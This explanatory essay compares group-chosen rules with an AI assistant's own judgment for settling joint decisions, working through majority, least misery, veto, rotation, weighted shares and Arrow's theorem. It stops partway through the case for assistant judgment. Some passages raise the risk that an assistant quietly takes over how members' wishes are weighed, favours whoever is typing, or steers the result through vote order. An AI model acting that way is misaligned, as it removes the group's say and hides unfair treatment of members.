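# Group-chosen rules or assistant judgment: how an AI assistant should settle joint decisions

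## What a joint decision is, and why the way of combining wishes matters

A joint decision is one choice that binds or affects every member of a group, such as when a family picks a film, a team sets a meeting time, or a few friends book a trip. The choice has to take each member's wishes into account, and since those wishes rarely match, somebody has to combine them. People have long done this by talking, voting, taking turns or giving way. They can now also ask an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that takes requests in ordinary language, to pick one answer for all of them.

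A group that does so can tell the assistant which rule to apply, such as going with the majority or dropping any option that a member can't stand. Or the members can describe what they want and leave the assistant to balance their interests case by case. Both approaches have defenders, and the choice matters because they can lead to different decisions even when the people and their wishes are the same.

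Some group tasks have a right answer that the members could find by pooling what they know. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which 138 groups of three did a hiring exercise of this kind, which required combining information spread across the members. An assistant facilitated the process in some of the groups. Choosing a trip is different because, once everyone has said how much they like each option, there may be no correct trip to discover, only the question of how much each person's preferences should count.

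### Three friends and one trip

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cai want to go away together and ask one assistant to choose among three trips. Each rates every trip from 0 (would hate it) to 10 (would love it).

| Trip | Ana | Ben | Cai | Sum | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 6 | 17 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 10 | 19 | 4 |

The nine ratings are the friends' preference profile, the full set of the members' ratings or rankings of the options. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a preference profile into one decision. In the formulas below, $r_i(a)$ is the rating that member $i$ gives to option $a$, and "arg max" means the option that makes the quantity after it largest.

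Majority is the most familiar rule. *Predicting Group Choices from Group Profiles* (2023) gives each option a score equal to the number of members who have chosen it:

$$a_{\text{majority}} = \arg\max_{a} \; \#\{\, i : a \text{ is member } i\text{'s top choice} \,\}$$

Ana and Ben both put A first and Cai puts C first, so A wins by two to one. (Strictly, this formula rewards the most first choices, which can be fewer than half. Here A has two out of three and the distinction makes no difference.)

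The next two rules use the strength of the ratings as well as their order. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, writes them side by side for two users, and they extend to any number of members. The additive rule chooses the option with the highest sum of ratings:

$$a_{\text{additive}} = \arg\max_{a} \; \sum_i r_i(a)$$

Least misery chooses the option whose lowest rating is highest:

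$$a_{\text{least misery}} = \arg\max_{a} \; \min_i r_i(a)$$

The additive rule picks C, which has 19 points against 17 each for A and B. The least misery rule picks B because its lowest rating, Ben's 5, is higher than the lowest rating for C (Ben's 4) or A (Cai's 0).

A veto lets members strike options off the list. In a simple version each member strikes the option that he or she rates lowest, and the group takes what is left:

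$$\text{remaining options} = \text{all options} \setminus \{\, \text{each member's lowest-rated option} \,\}$$

Ana and Ben both strike C and Cai strikes A, so B happens to be the only trip left. If Ben had rated B at 4 and C at 5, he would have struck B, and no trip would have been left. With ten trips on the list, at least seven would have survived. So a veto usually needs a second rule to choose among the survivors or to say what happens when there are none.

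Turn-taking gives the whole choice to one member at a time. If $i(t)$ is the member whose turn it is on occasion $t$, then

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \; r_{i(t)}(a)$$

If the friends take turns choosing, they go on trip A when it is Ana's or Ben's turn and on trip C when it is Cai's. This rule makes most sense over a series of decisions, where someone who has a bad weekend now gets a good one later, and it doesn't determine who chooses first.

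Weighted shares, finally, let each member's vote or rating count in proportion to an agreed weight $w_i$:

$$a_{\text{weighted}} = \arg\max_{a} \; \sum_i w_i \, r_i(a), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

If Ana is paying for most of the trip, the friends might agree on weights of 0.6 for her and 0.2 each for Ben and Cai. Option A then wins with a score of 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.0, while B and C score 5.8 each.

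No weighted sum of these ratings can select trip B, the trip that nobody minds and that least misery and the veto both select. Compared with B, trip A is worth 3 points more to Ana, 3 more to Ben and 6 fewer to Cai. Trip C is worth 1 point less than B to Ana, 1 less to Ben and 4 more to Cai. Ana and Ben have the same differences in both comparisons, so only Cai's share of the total weight, $c$, matters. A beats B by $3(1-c) - 6c = 3 - 9c$, which is positive whenever $c$ is below 1/3. C beats B by $4c - (1-c) = 5c - 1$, which is positive whenever $c$ is above 1/5. Every possible $c$ meets at least one of those conditions, so B always loses to A or C. A wins when $c$ is below 2/7, about 0.29, and C wins when it is above that.

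### The ratings alone do not fix the decision

When the six ordinary rules are applied correctly to the same nine ratings, each of the three trips wins under at least two of them. Even if the friends rated the trips again more carefully, they would not know where to go until they knew how to combine the ratings. Du makes the general point with just two rules. If the additive rule and least misery select different options for the same preference profile, the ratings alone do not determine the choice, even if other reasonable rules exist.

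How often the rules disagree depends on the ratings. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (Lubos, Tran and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three users rate four films from 1 to 5, and one film gets 5, 4 and 5. That film wins by majority, by sum and by least misery, so it doesn't matter which of the three rules such a group asks for, or whether it asks for one at all. The rules can pick different films when one member strongly dislikes what the others love.

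Judith Masthoff's standard example comes from *Group modeling* (2004), a study of how a television could choose programmes for several viewers at once. Three imaginary viewers rate ten clips from 1 to 10. Two rate the first clip 10 and the third rates it 1. Masthoff applies ten strategies, some with variants, to these ratings. Counting first choices puts the disputed clip first, adding the ratings puts it sixth, and least misery puts it last. A strategy she calls "average without misery", which drops any clip that a viewer rates below some threshold and ranks the rest by average rating, never shows it.

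If the three friends used that last strategy, the winner would depend on the threshold. A threshold of 4 rules out trip A because of Cai's 0, and C wins on points. A threshold of 5 also rules out C because of Ben's 4, leaving B. The friends could agree on the strategy and still forget to discuss the threshold.

Voting theory offers tests for choosing between rules, but people dispute them. One of the oldest, which Masthoff traces to Condorcet in 1785, is that an option should win if a majority prefers it to each of the alternatives. Trip A passes, since Ana and Ben both prefer it to B and to C. Masthoff rejects the test because an item rated 10, 1 and 10 would beat others rated 9, 9 and 9, making one person miserable to give the other two one extra point each. Whether that objection convinces depends on whether one member's strong dislike should be able to outweigh the mild preference of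 two, and the rules differ on exactly this question. She also cites Kenneth Arrow's 1950 proof that no voting system can have every property that people find desirable, and suggests that this may be why countries and institutions vote in such different ways. She quotes a count of 70 different systems used in the national elections of 27 democracies over 45 years.

The additive rule treats a point from Cai as equal to a point from Ana, but people use rating scales differently. Masthoff notes that some use only the ends while others stay in the middle. Suppose Cai feels exactly the same about the trips but rates more mildly, writing 2, 6 and 8 instead of 0, 6 and 10. The sums become 19 for A and 17 for each of the others, so the additive rule switches from C to A. Majority still gives A and least misery still gives B. The additive rule therefore depends on the members' numbers meaning the same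 thing. Majority avoids that assumption but ignores how strongly anybody feels.

### Who settles how to combine the wishes

The friends now have a choice about how to pick the trip. If they state an aggregation rule and tell the assistant to apply it, they are using a group-chosen rule. The rule could be "Take the trip with the highest total" or "Ana decides this year, Ben next year, Cai the year after". The assistant then has to read the wishes correctly and apply the rule to them.

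Under assistant judgment there is no stated rule, and the assistant weighs the members' interests case by case. It might choose B because everybody can live with it. Least misery also selects B, but that doesn't mean the assistant followed that rule, and it could reason quite differently about next month's options. Du makes this point when classifying language models' choices, noting that a choice that agrees with a rule's output is no evidence that the model applied the rule. Judgment can also draw on information that a rating leaves out. A 0 from Cai might mean boredom, a bad back or no money for the flight, and a person or an assistant who knows the reason may well treat the 0 differently.

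Du distinguishes three things that are easily confused. Rule execution is whether the assistant can correctly carry out a procedure that somebody has named. The aggregation choice is how the preferences are combined when nobody has named a procedure. Aggregation-rule authority, or rule authority for short, is the right to decide how to combine the members' preferences. An assistant that adds nine numbers correctly has shown that it can execute the additive rule, but not that anybody asked it to add.

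Members still have rule authority when they don't mention it. If the friends paste in their ratings and write "pick one for us", an assistant that answers "C" has settled both where to go and how much Cai's enthusiasm counts against the others' lukewarm scores. The friends see only the first decision, though they might have approved of the second had they seen it. They can also give the assistant this authority on purpose, by telling it to combine their wishes in whatever way it finds reasonable. That differs from never having thought about how to combine them, even if the assistant picks the same trip.

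### From built-in rules to assistants without one

Researchers faced this problem well before chatbots. A recommender system is software that suggests films, songs or products based on what it knows of a person's tastes, and from the late 1990s a few research teams built versions for several people at once. Each early version had a built-in rule for combining the group's tastes, and these rules differed.

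MusicFX, from 1998, chose the music in a company fitness centre. According to Masthoff, members rated each music station from −2 to +2, and the system added 2 to every rating and squared the result, which widened the gap between popular stations and tolerable ones. It then used a form of average without misery and made a weighted random choice among the top stations, so that the same one did not play all day. Intrigue, which recommended sights to groups of tourists, used a weighted sum in which children and disabled visitors counted for more. PolyLens recommended films to small groups and used least misery, on the assumption that a small group is about as happy as its least happy member. *PolyLens* (O'Connor, Cosley and colleagues, 2001) reports a nine-month trial with 819 users and lists "the rights of group members" among the design questions for such systems. *Adaptive Radio* used only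 its listeners' dislikes, which in effect gave each listener a veto.

In all of these systems, the designers chose the rule they thought suitable. Masthoff pointed out in 2004 that nobody had investigated what effect a different rule would have had in the three main systems of the time (MusicFX, PolyLens and Intrigue). Users sometimes worked out the rule anyway. An early version of MusicFX removed any genre that a person currently in the gym "hated", and *More Than the Sum of Its Members* (Jameson, 2004) describes members who changed their ratings to "hate" to force the music off at once.

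Unlike systems with a built-in rule, Jameson's own prototype let users choose how their wishes were combined, twenty years before the assistants that people now use. The Travel Decision Forum helped people who could not meet face to face agree on what they wanted from a shared holiday. An animated mediator proposed compromises, using a mechanism that users selected in a dialog box. One option was the median, which for three members is the middle of their three ratings for each feature of the holiday, so nobody gains by exaggerating. Members could also attach a short reason to a rating, such as an injury that rules out hiking, which a rule would ignore.

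Ricci and Delić (2025) write in *Widening the Role of Group Recommender Systems with CAJO* that after more than two decades of research no large platform had adopted a group recommender, and that such systems "can even be labeled as failures" next to the ones that serve individuals. They give two reasons that seem plausible. The prototypes were built to answer research questions and never became available for others to develop, and people already make joint decisions in messaging apps and are unlikely to move to a separate program. They also argue that the field tried to compute a choice that satisfies everyone, which does not exist, when groups needed other kinds of help, such as deciding how to decide.

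Language-model assistants change the second of those reasons, because they can take part in the conversation. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced shared chats and suggested using them to find a restaurant that suits everyone, or to settle a friendly debate with "an impartial referee". OpenAI later withdrew the feature, and according to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody could start or join a group chat after July 9, 2026. But people can still share an assistant at work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a product that lets anyone in a channel of the messaging service Slack give tasks to the same Claude.

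These assistants need no built-in rule for combining wishes, and they can read "I'm completely flexible" and "anything but horror" as readily as a 6 or a 0. Lubos and colleagues suggest that a language model could choose the rule itself, for instance by switching to one that favours a user whose wishes the group has overlooked for some time. But without a built-in rule, possibly nobody has decided how to combine the wishes, neither a designer in advance nor the group on the day. In Du's tests, three current models usually just named an option when the request mentioned no rule.

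Model design gives little guidance either. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) notes that standard chat formats have a single "user" role and that models are trained to respond well to that one user. If Ana is typing, nothing in the format marks Ben and Cai as having an equal claim. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) models several users separately and gives each a priority weight, but the weights are "externally specified", so someone outside the model has to set them, and for three friends planning a trip it's not obvious who that would be.

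### Where the two approaches part

Much of the disagreement is about legibility and contestability. Legibility is how well members can see, predict and check how their wishes led to the decision. Contestability is how well a member can challenge the decision on stated grounds and get it changed. Known rules are easy to explain briefly. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (Felfernig, Tintarev and colleagues, 2018) gives sample explanations for several of them. For least misery, the explanation is that the item "avoids misery within the group". Ben could check that claim against the table in a few seconds. An assistant that used its judgment can also explain its decision, often at greater length, but people disagree about whether its explanation gives Ben anything he can check or argue with.

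Defenders of judgment reply that the friends need some way of choosing a rule. Ana and Ben will probably like majority, which gives them A, while Cai will prefer the additive rule, which gives C. A vote on the rule would itself go by majority, and Cai could fairly ask who decided that. This is the regress of rules: each choice of a rule needs another rule for making it. Real groups do stop somewhere, but it is less clear that all the members would accept where they stop. An assistant that picks the stopping point for them has taken over rule authority.

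Members can also have unequal stakes, meaning that some gain or lose more by the decision than others. Suppose that trip A is a week on a boat and that Cai gets badly seasick. Under majority rule, how much Cai would suffer makes no difference, because Cai has one vote like everybody else. Under the additive rule it counts only to a limited extent, because Cai can't score the trip below 0. Weighted shares could give Cai more say, but the friends would have to know about the seasickness when they agree on the weights, and they would need different weights for the next trip. An assistant could adjust on the spot, but it could also misjudge the stakes or believe whoever complains most.

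What people want from an assistant in this position is also an open question. Members may like a rule until it sends them somewhere they hate, and they may be glad to let an assistant balance their wishes until they suspect it gives more weight to those of the person typing. Their preferences could change after the decision, and Ana's could differ from Cai's.

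## The case for a rule the group has chosen

Suppose Ana types the request, the assistant answers "trip A", and Cai, who gave A a 0, wonders whether the assistant favored Ana because she was the one talking to it. Cai can ask for its reasons but can't easily rule out favoritism. If the friends had told the assistant beforehand that the trip with the most first choices wins, Cai wouldn't like trip A any better but could count the first choices and see why it won. Defenders of group-chosen rules think being able to check the result this way matters a lot. They also think that the people who live with a decision should decide how to combine their wishes, and that a rule saves work when the same kind of decision recurs.

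### The same standard for every member

Felfernig and colleagues describe a fair group recommendation as one that doesn't favor or discriminate against particular members. Voting theorists have an exact test for this called anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same if two voters exchange ballots before handing them in (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*). If Ana and Cai exchange their columns of ratings, majority, the additive rule and least misery each pick the same trip as before, regardless of who typed the request or complained loudest.

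An assistant using its judgment might pass the same test, but the friends would have to run the request twice with the names switched to find out, and passing this month wouldn't guarantee passing next month. They can see that a stated rule is anonymous before they use it.

Consistency of this kind is a standard part of what psychologists call procedural fairness, the fairness of how a decision is made, as distinct from the decision itself. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024) lists six components of procedural fairness, including consistency, suppression of bias, accuracy, ethicality and representativeness. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) trace the research back to the finding that people judge the same outcome fair or unfair depending on how it was reached, and will accept an unfavorable outcome from a fair procedure. Thibaut and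 Walker's influential explanation is that people find a result fairer when they had some control over it. Lee and colleagues count influence over the rules for interpreting the evidence as part of that control, and a group that chooses its own rule has this influence.

Their own experiment suggests that announcing a rule is not enough. They had 23 groups, 71 people in all, divide goods using Spliddit, a website that runs fair-division algorithms. Explaining the algorithm's standard of fairness did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing how the inputs led to the result raised perceived fairness in some cases and lowered it in others. Letting the group adjust the division together afterwards consistently helped. Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, also found that transparency affects people's perceptions in a more nuanced way than earlier work had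 suggested.

These results don't refute the case for group-chosen rules, because Lee's groups received their standard ready-made and had no part in choosing it. They do suggest that a rule which a group merely reads about, say because the assistant proposed it and nobody objected, may earn little goodwill. (A group can also re-divide goods after the fact in a way that it can't re-divide a weekend.)

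### Who should hold rule authority

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) put the moral case strongly in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*. They study repeated choices in which each option gives every group member some reward, and they object that work on such problems nearly always measures fairness by results, such as the highest total or the smallest inequality. Each of these measures imposes a value from outside the group. Caiata and colleagues also prove that giving members a fair say is in general incompatible with fair results, so somebody has to choose between them. If no measure is neutral, the people affected have a better claim to make that choice than the assistant does.

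Caiata and colleagues also retell a courtroom story from the psychologists Lind and Tyler. A judge dismissed a woman's traffic case, the best result she could have had, but she left angry because he had never heard her evidence. Caiata and colleagues read this as proof that people want a voice. They are right, but the story also supports assistant judgment, because the woman wanted the judge to listen to her reasons and majority rule takes no account of reasons. An assistant that reads Cai's paragraph about seasickness arguably gives Cai more of the hearing that the woman wanted than a count of first choices would.

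Conitzer and colleagues approach rule authority through the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. The usual method assumes that all the raters share one underlying standard. When they don't, Conitzer and colleagues say, fitting one model to their comparisons aggregates their preferences in an opaque or flawed way. Some common versions implicitly use the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, though probably nobody chose that rule.

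To remedy this, they propose adding an explicit aggregation step in which the designers state the rule. They expect this to be fairer and more widely accepted, and they warn that ad hoc methods may marginalize whole groups and cause conflict. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a later survey, similarly argues for handling disagreement in explicit and principled ways.

Both works concern models that serve large populations, whose rules developers would mostly choose, so applying them to three friends takes an extra step. An assistant's habits in weighing Ana against Cai may well come from this kind of training, so leaving the rule unstated could mean using one that nobody in the group has seen. That supports stating a rule. Whether the members should choose it depends more on the argument from Caiata and colleagues, or on *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*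 (2026), which treats who set the standards as part of any judgment of whether a system is just.

### Majority

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must return a result for every possible set of votes, though the result may be a tie. It must be anonymous, meaning that the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote. It must be neutral, meaning that if everyone swaps their votes for X and Y, the result swaps too. And it must be positively responsive, meaning that if X is tied or ahead and one member moves towards X, X wins outright.

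The proof is short. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If X and Y have equal votes, swapping them changes nothing, so neutrality requires a tie. If a member who abstained then votes for X, X wins by responsiveness, and it keeps winning as more abstainers join. Any lead can arise this way, so the side with more votes always wins. Members who want a different rule for a two-way choice therefore have to say which condition they would drop. They may have a good reason to drop one, since none of the four involves how strongly members feel.

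May's result doesn't extend to three options. Suppose the friends are choosing dinner. Ana ranks Thai over pizza over curry, Ben ranks pizza over curry over Thai, and Cai ranks curry over Thai over pizza. Two of them prefer Thai to pizza, two prefer pizza to curry, and two prefer curry to Thai, so whatever they eat, a majority would rather have had something else. If the assistant runs the vote in pairs, the dish it leaves until last always wins. If the first vote is pizza against curry, pizza wins and then loses to Thai. If the first vote is Thai against curry, curry wins and then loses to pizza. The assistant can therefore choose the dinner by setting the order of the votes, even while applying majority rule correctly.

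Conitzer and colleagues give a larger example in which 23 voters rank three options and the majorities form the same kind of circle. The Borda count elects C. Instant runoff, which drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices, elects A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority preference, elects B. So a group that asks for "whatever most of us want" may still need to say which voting rule to use.

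Their restaurant example is even closer to what an assistant does. In a group going out to dinner, 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. Then somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split 26% to 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices. The example is artificial, but an assistant asked to suggest weekend trips could easily split the vote by offering three hiking trips and one beach trip. The friends can protect themselves by agreeing on the list before they vote, or by voting on the type of trip first.

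Majority voting can also make the same person lose repeatedly. If each of the three friends is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others, the other two outvote any given member a quarter of the time, or about five times in twenty decisions. But if Ana and Ben always want hills and Cai always wants the coast, they outvote Cai all twenty times, even though every vote is anonymous and anyone can check it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues more generally that even a transparent process can't secure the legitimacy of its results if one group loses out over a long period.

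### Veto

The other members cannot outvote a veto, and that may be the only part of the rule that matters to someone with an allergy or a fear of flying.

How much protection it gives depends on the number of strikes. With one strike each, Cai can remove the boat trip but then has nothing left to use against the ski trip. With unlimited strikes Cai is safe from everything, but so is everybody else, and the list may empty. Suppose each member finds any given option unacceptable with a probability of 0.3, independently of the others. An option survives $n$ members with probability $0.7^n$, so the chance that none of five options survives is

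$$(1 - 0.7^n)^5$$

This is about 12% for three friends and about 53% for a party of six. Friends' tastes are usually more alike than this assumes, which helps, but unlimited vetoes are still better suited to small groups with long lists.

When every option is vetoed, the group usually gets whatever would have happened without a decision, so the friends stay at home. A member who is content with that risks less by vetoing than one who badly wants to get away. If Ben is happy at home, he can strike everything except his favorite trip and wait for Ana and Cai to give in, without breaking any rule. The group could agree beforehand that if the list empties, the option with the fewest strikes comes back, but then a veto is only a vote against an option, and the member with the allergy loses the guarantee.

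A veto also rewards exaggeration, as gym members who used MusicFX discovered. Asking for a short reason with each veto would probably discourage casual ones, but someone would then have to decide whether each reason is good enough, so the group would be relying on judgment again.

### Turn-taking, and credit for those who lost

Rotation is the simplest answer to Cai's twenty defeats. Caiata and colleagues supply the theory for it. They define a member's decision share as the proportion of choices that go to an option the member likes best. A policy is procedurally fair if its choices can be divided into $N$ equal shares, one per member, with each share going entirely to that member's favorites. They score how close a policy comes to this on a scale from 0 to 1. If two members always want one option and a third always wants another, choosing each half the time scores 5/6. By the same method,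 majority rule, which always picks the first option, scores 2/3, and a rotation that gives the third member every third choice scores 1.

Such a policy guarantees each member, on average, at least $1/N$ of the most that he or she could get. The member's favorite comes up at least $1/N$ of the time, and the outcome the rest of the time can't be worth less than zero.

That floor can be low. If the three friends rotate and the same three trips are available each year, they go on A, A and C over three years. Ana's average rating is 7.7, Ben's is 6.7 and Cai's is 3.3, exactly a third of Cai's top rating of 10. If they took trip B every year, Cai would average 6, and Ana and Ben would each average 1.7 points less than under the rotation. But B is nobody's first choice, so a rotation never selects it, and neither does any policy that meets the definition above.

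Caiata and colleagues accept this. In their example, one child always gets the second-best car seat while another alternates between the front seat and the worst one. The first child may do well on average but never sits in front, and the researchers deny that a good second choice makes up for that. They don't consider it a defect if giving everyone equal say loses some efficiency. This seems right for children and car seats, where the front seat is partly about status. It's much less convincing for the friends, who would probably all take B if somebody pointed it out.

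Rotation also takes no account of how much each occasion matters. If the friends take turns at everything, Ana might get to pick a film, Ben the summer holiday and Cai a takeaway. If a holiday matters twenty times as much as a film or a takeaway, Ben has had about 91% of the say, even though each friend has had one turn. A separate rotation for holidays solves that, but each friend then chooses only once every three years, and some groups won't last that long.

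Some systems keep score more finely by giving extra weight to members who lost out before. Felfernig and colleagues describe one by Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues, which adjusts its predictions of what members will like in the light of earlier decisions and takes personality into account. A member with a strong personality who did badly last time gets compensation at the very next decision. They also set out a scheme from Stettinger and colleagues that needs only arithmetic. Let $f_i$ be the share of past decisions that supported member $i$'s preference, and $\bar f$ the group's average. The member's weight $w_i$ then becomes

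$$w_i' = w_i \times (1 + \bar f - f_i)$$

In the worked example, three users got their way in four, six and eight of eight decisions. On average they got their way 75% of the time, so the first user's weights rise by a quarter, the second's stay the same and the third's fall by a quarter. The system can tell the group that it gave more consideration to someone who had been at a disadvantage, and anyone can check the count.

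The correction gives a lone dissenter little protection. In the example, Ana and Ben always want hills and Cai always wants the coast. If all three care equally and start each time from equal weights, and $c$ is the share of past trips that went to the coast, the formula gives Ana and Ben a combined weight of $(4+4c)/3$ and Cai a weight of $(5-4c)/3$. Cai wins only when $c$ is below 1/8. Over a long series Cai therefore gets about one trip in eight, against one in three under plain rotation. A lone dissenter in a group of four never wins, because even after losing every time, he or she has a weight of 7/4 against a combined 9/4 for the other three. To protect a lone dissenter, a group would have to enlarge the correction.

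Members can also game the scheme. Someone who doesn't care which film the group watches tonight can claim to prefer the one that is sure to lose, and so gain credit to use when the group chooses a holiday.

### Weighted shares

Equal say is sometimes the wrong standard. If Ana pays 60% of the rent on a holiday house, or if only Cai has to sleep next to the road, the friends may think it fair to give that person more say. Weighted shares let them write this into the rule. Such shares deliberately break anonymity, and Conitzer and colleagues accept that this can be justified, for example when some people giving feedback are more experienced than others.

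The difficulty with weighted voting is that a member's power can be very different from their weight. If Ana has a weight of 0.6, Ben and Cai have 0.2 each, and the larger total wins, Ana decides everything, even though Ben and Cai pay 40% between them. If two members instead have 0.49 each and a third has 0.02, any two of them make a majority, so the member who pays 2% has as much power as either of those who pay 49%.

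Weighting ratings instead of votes reduces the problem. Ana's weight is now three times Ben's and three times Cai's, so the other two win if their combined preference for the rival option is more than three times hers. If Ana prefers X to Y by 2 points, Y wins if Ben and Cai prefer it by a combined 7 points. But on a scale from 0 to 10 their combined preference can't exceed 20 points, so Ana wins whenever she prefers an option by 7 or more. She could exploit this by rating every option either 10 or 0. If the three agree to cap each member's weight at half the total, no one can decide a vote alone, though a member with half can still block any option.

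Weights also become unsuitable when the decision changes. Shares based on who paid for the house are no guide to who should pick the restaurant, and a group that reuses them out of habit unintentionally extends Ana's privilege.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Each of these rules fails somewhere, and Kenneth Arrow's theorem limits what a search for a better one can find. As Conitzer and colleagues state it, Arrow considered rules that turn the members' rankings into a group ranking, and he set four conditions. The rule should work for any set of rankings. The group's ranking should be complete and free of cycles. If everyone prefers X to Y, so should the group. And the group's order of X and Y should depend only on how the members order those two, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. When there are at least three options, the only rules that meet all four conditions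 are dictatorships, in which one member's preferences always prevail.

The rules above fail in ways consistent with the theorem. Voting in pairs can produce a cycle, as it did with the three dinners. Counting first choices violates independence, since splitting the Chinese restaurant into two options made the Indian one win although nobody had changed their mind about either. Turn-taking makes one friend a dictator on each occasion, which the friends tolerate because the role rotates.

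Arrow's theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule breaks one of the conditions for some set of rankings. It does not show that groups can't decide well, that all rules are equally bad, or that a given rule will break a condition often. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual practical lesson, which is to relax independence so that many workable methods become available. The theorem also doesn't apply to a rule that uses ratings whose sizes mean the same for every member. If members use the scale alike, the additive rule satisfies close equivalents of all four conditions and has no dictator.

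Arrow's theorem can apply to an assistant's judgment as well as to a stated rule. If the assistant sees only rankings and turns them into a group ranking in a consistent way, it is following an aggregation rule in Arrow's sense, even if no one has stated that rule. The assistant can avoid the theorem's limits by using more information, such as the reasons people give, but a stated rule can do the same. The theorem is therefore not a reason to leave decisions to judgment, though people sometimes take it as one.

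Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved a related result: every reasonable voting rule will sometimes reward a member for misreporting. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people rate a proposal and the group uses the average. Two rate it 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so honest ratings would average 5. The third person can bring the average down to 4, closer to 3, by rating it 0. This is a real drawback of announcing a rule, since members can't plan around a method they don't know. Conitzer and colleagues reply that one often can't count on such ignorance, just as secrecy is a poor basis for computer security. It's also awkward to defend an assistant on the ground that the members don't know how it works.

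### When a rule repays the effort of agreeing on it

The classic legal treatment of the argument from saved effort is Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). It compares rules such as a speed limit, whose content is settled before anyone acts, with standards such as "drive safely", whose content is settled afterwards, when somebody applies them to a case. Rules usually take more effort to create but less to use, both for people trying to work out what to do and for whoever has to judge their actions. A group-chosen rule is like the speed limit, and asking the assistant to be fair is like the standard.

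Suppose the friends need 20 minutes to agree on a rule and 1 minute to apply it each time, while checking a case-by-case judgment takes 3 minutes. After $n$ decisions the rule has cost $20 + n$ minutes and judgment $3n$. These are equal when

$$n = \frac{20}{3 - 1} = 10$$

and from the eleventh decision on the rule is cheaper. It pays for a weekly film night within three months. For an annual holiday it takes over a decade.

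Counting mistakes changes how the two approaches compare. A decision is wrong if the members would agree, looking back, that they should have made it differently. The total time per decision under each approach is the time spent deciding, plus the minutes lost to a wrong decision multiplied by how often the approach goes wrong.

| Rule goes wrong | Judgment goes wrong | Cost of a wrong decision | Rule, per decision | Judgment, per decision | Break-even |
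|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | never | none | 1 min | 3 min | 10 decisions |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 20 min | 2 min | 5 min | about 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 20 min | 3 min | 4 min | 20 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 40 min | 5 min | 5 min | never |

These error rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for real groups, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The rule saves 2 minutes per decision, so it stops being worthwhile once its extra mistakes waste more than 2 minutes per decision on average.

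The starting figures are also debatable. If three people each spend 20 minutes agreeing on a rule, it takes 60 minutes of their combined time. If all three then check every judgment, while only one person is needed to apply the rule, the break-even comes at 60/(9 − 1), or between seven and eight decisions. If only one of them checks, it comes at 30. If nobody checks, judgment takes none of their time and the rule can't save any, but then nobody is looking for the favoritism that worried Cai. A simpler rule, such as "most first choices, toss a coin for ties", takes a minute to agree on and saves time from the first decision.

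Kaplow also considers what people do beforehand. When they can easily find out how a rule applies to their plans, they are more likely to follow it. If Ana knows that March is her turn, she can look up train fares in January. If Ben knows that strikes close on Thursday, he will read the list by Wednesday. Members can't prepare this way for a judgment the assistant hasn't made yet.

Kaplow also warns against confusing when a law gets its content with how detailed it is. A group-chosen rule can be detailed too. The friends could agree on majority vote, with one strike each and a separate rotation for holidays, and the assistant would apply all of that as quickly as a simple count. Agreeing on the extra detail would take longer than the 20 minutes, but the rule should go wrong less often, though it can't cover cases that nobody foresaw.

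For large decisions, the time a rule saves hardly matters. If a badly chosen holiday is as bad for the friends as losing two eight-hour days, or 960 minutes, the 2 minutes the rule saves are cancelled out once it leads to a bad choice about 0.2 percentage points more often than judgment does. The choice between them then depends almost entirely on which leads to fewer bad decisions.

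## The case for the assistant's judgment

People who favor assistant judgment think it often makes fewer mistakes than a rule, which is what matters for large decisions. A rule uses only the information the friends decided to collect when they agreed on it, while an assistant can consider anything they mention, including things nobody expected to matter.

### How an assistant balances interests

Suppose the friends describe what they want in a group chat instead of rating three trips. Ana has wanted to sail for years, Ben will go anywhere cheap, and Cai gets seasick but loves being near water. The assistant has to turn these remarks into preferences and constraints, estimate how much each matters, propose a trip, and revise it when somebody objects.

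Papachristou, Yang and Hsu (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Collective Decision-Making*, describe a system that does this for office meetings. A language model, given different instructions at each stage, chats privately with each member and condenses the conversation into a short list of preferences. It uses these lists to propose several options, each with the names of the members it suits and the reasons for it. It then scores every option for every member, from 0 if the option meets none of their preferences to 3 if it meets all of them. The members see the options and chat again, and the system tries to improve on the best option so far.

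The researchers tested the system in the summer of 2023 with GPT-3.5, on 120 meetings at an invented medical start-up whose employees were also played by language models. In meetings of five, with two options per round, the option chosen after four rounds met at least one preference for 65% of the attendees. The figure was 49% when the system received everyone's preferences in writing and had a single attempt, and 36% after a single round of chat. The benefit seems to come from revising after objections, since one round of chat did worse than none. The researchers think the first chat can leave things unclear and later questions clarify them.

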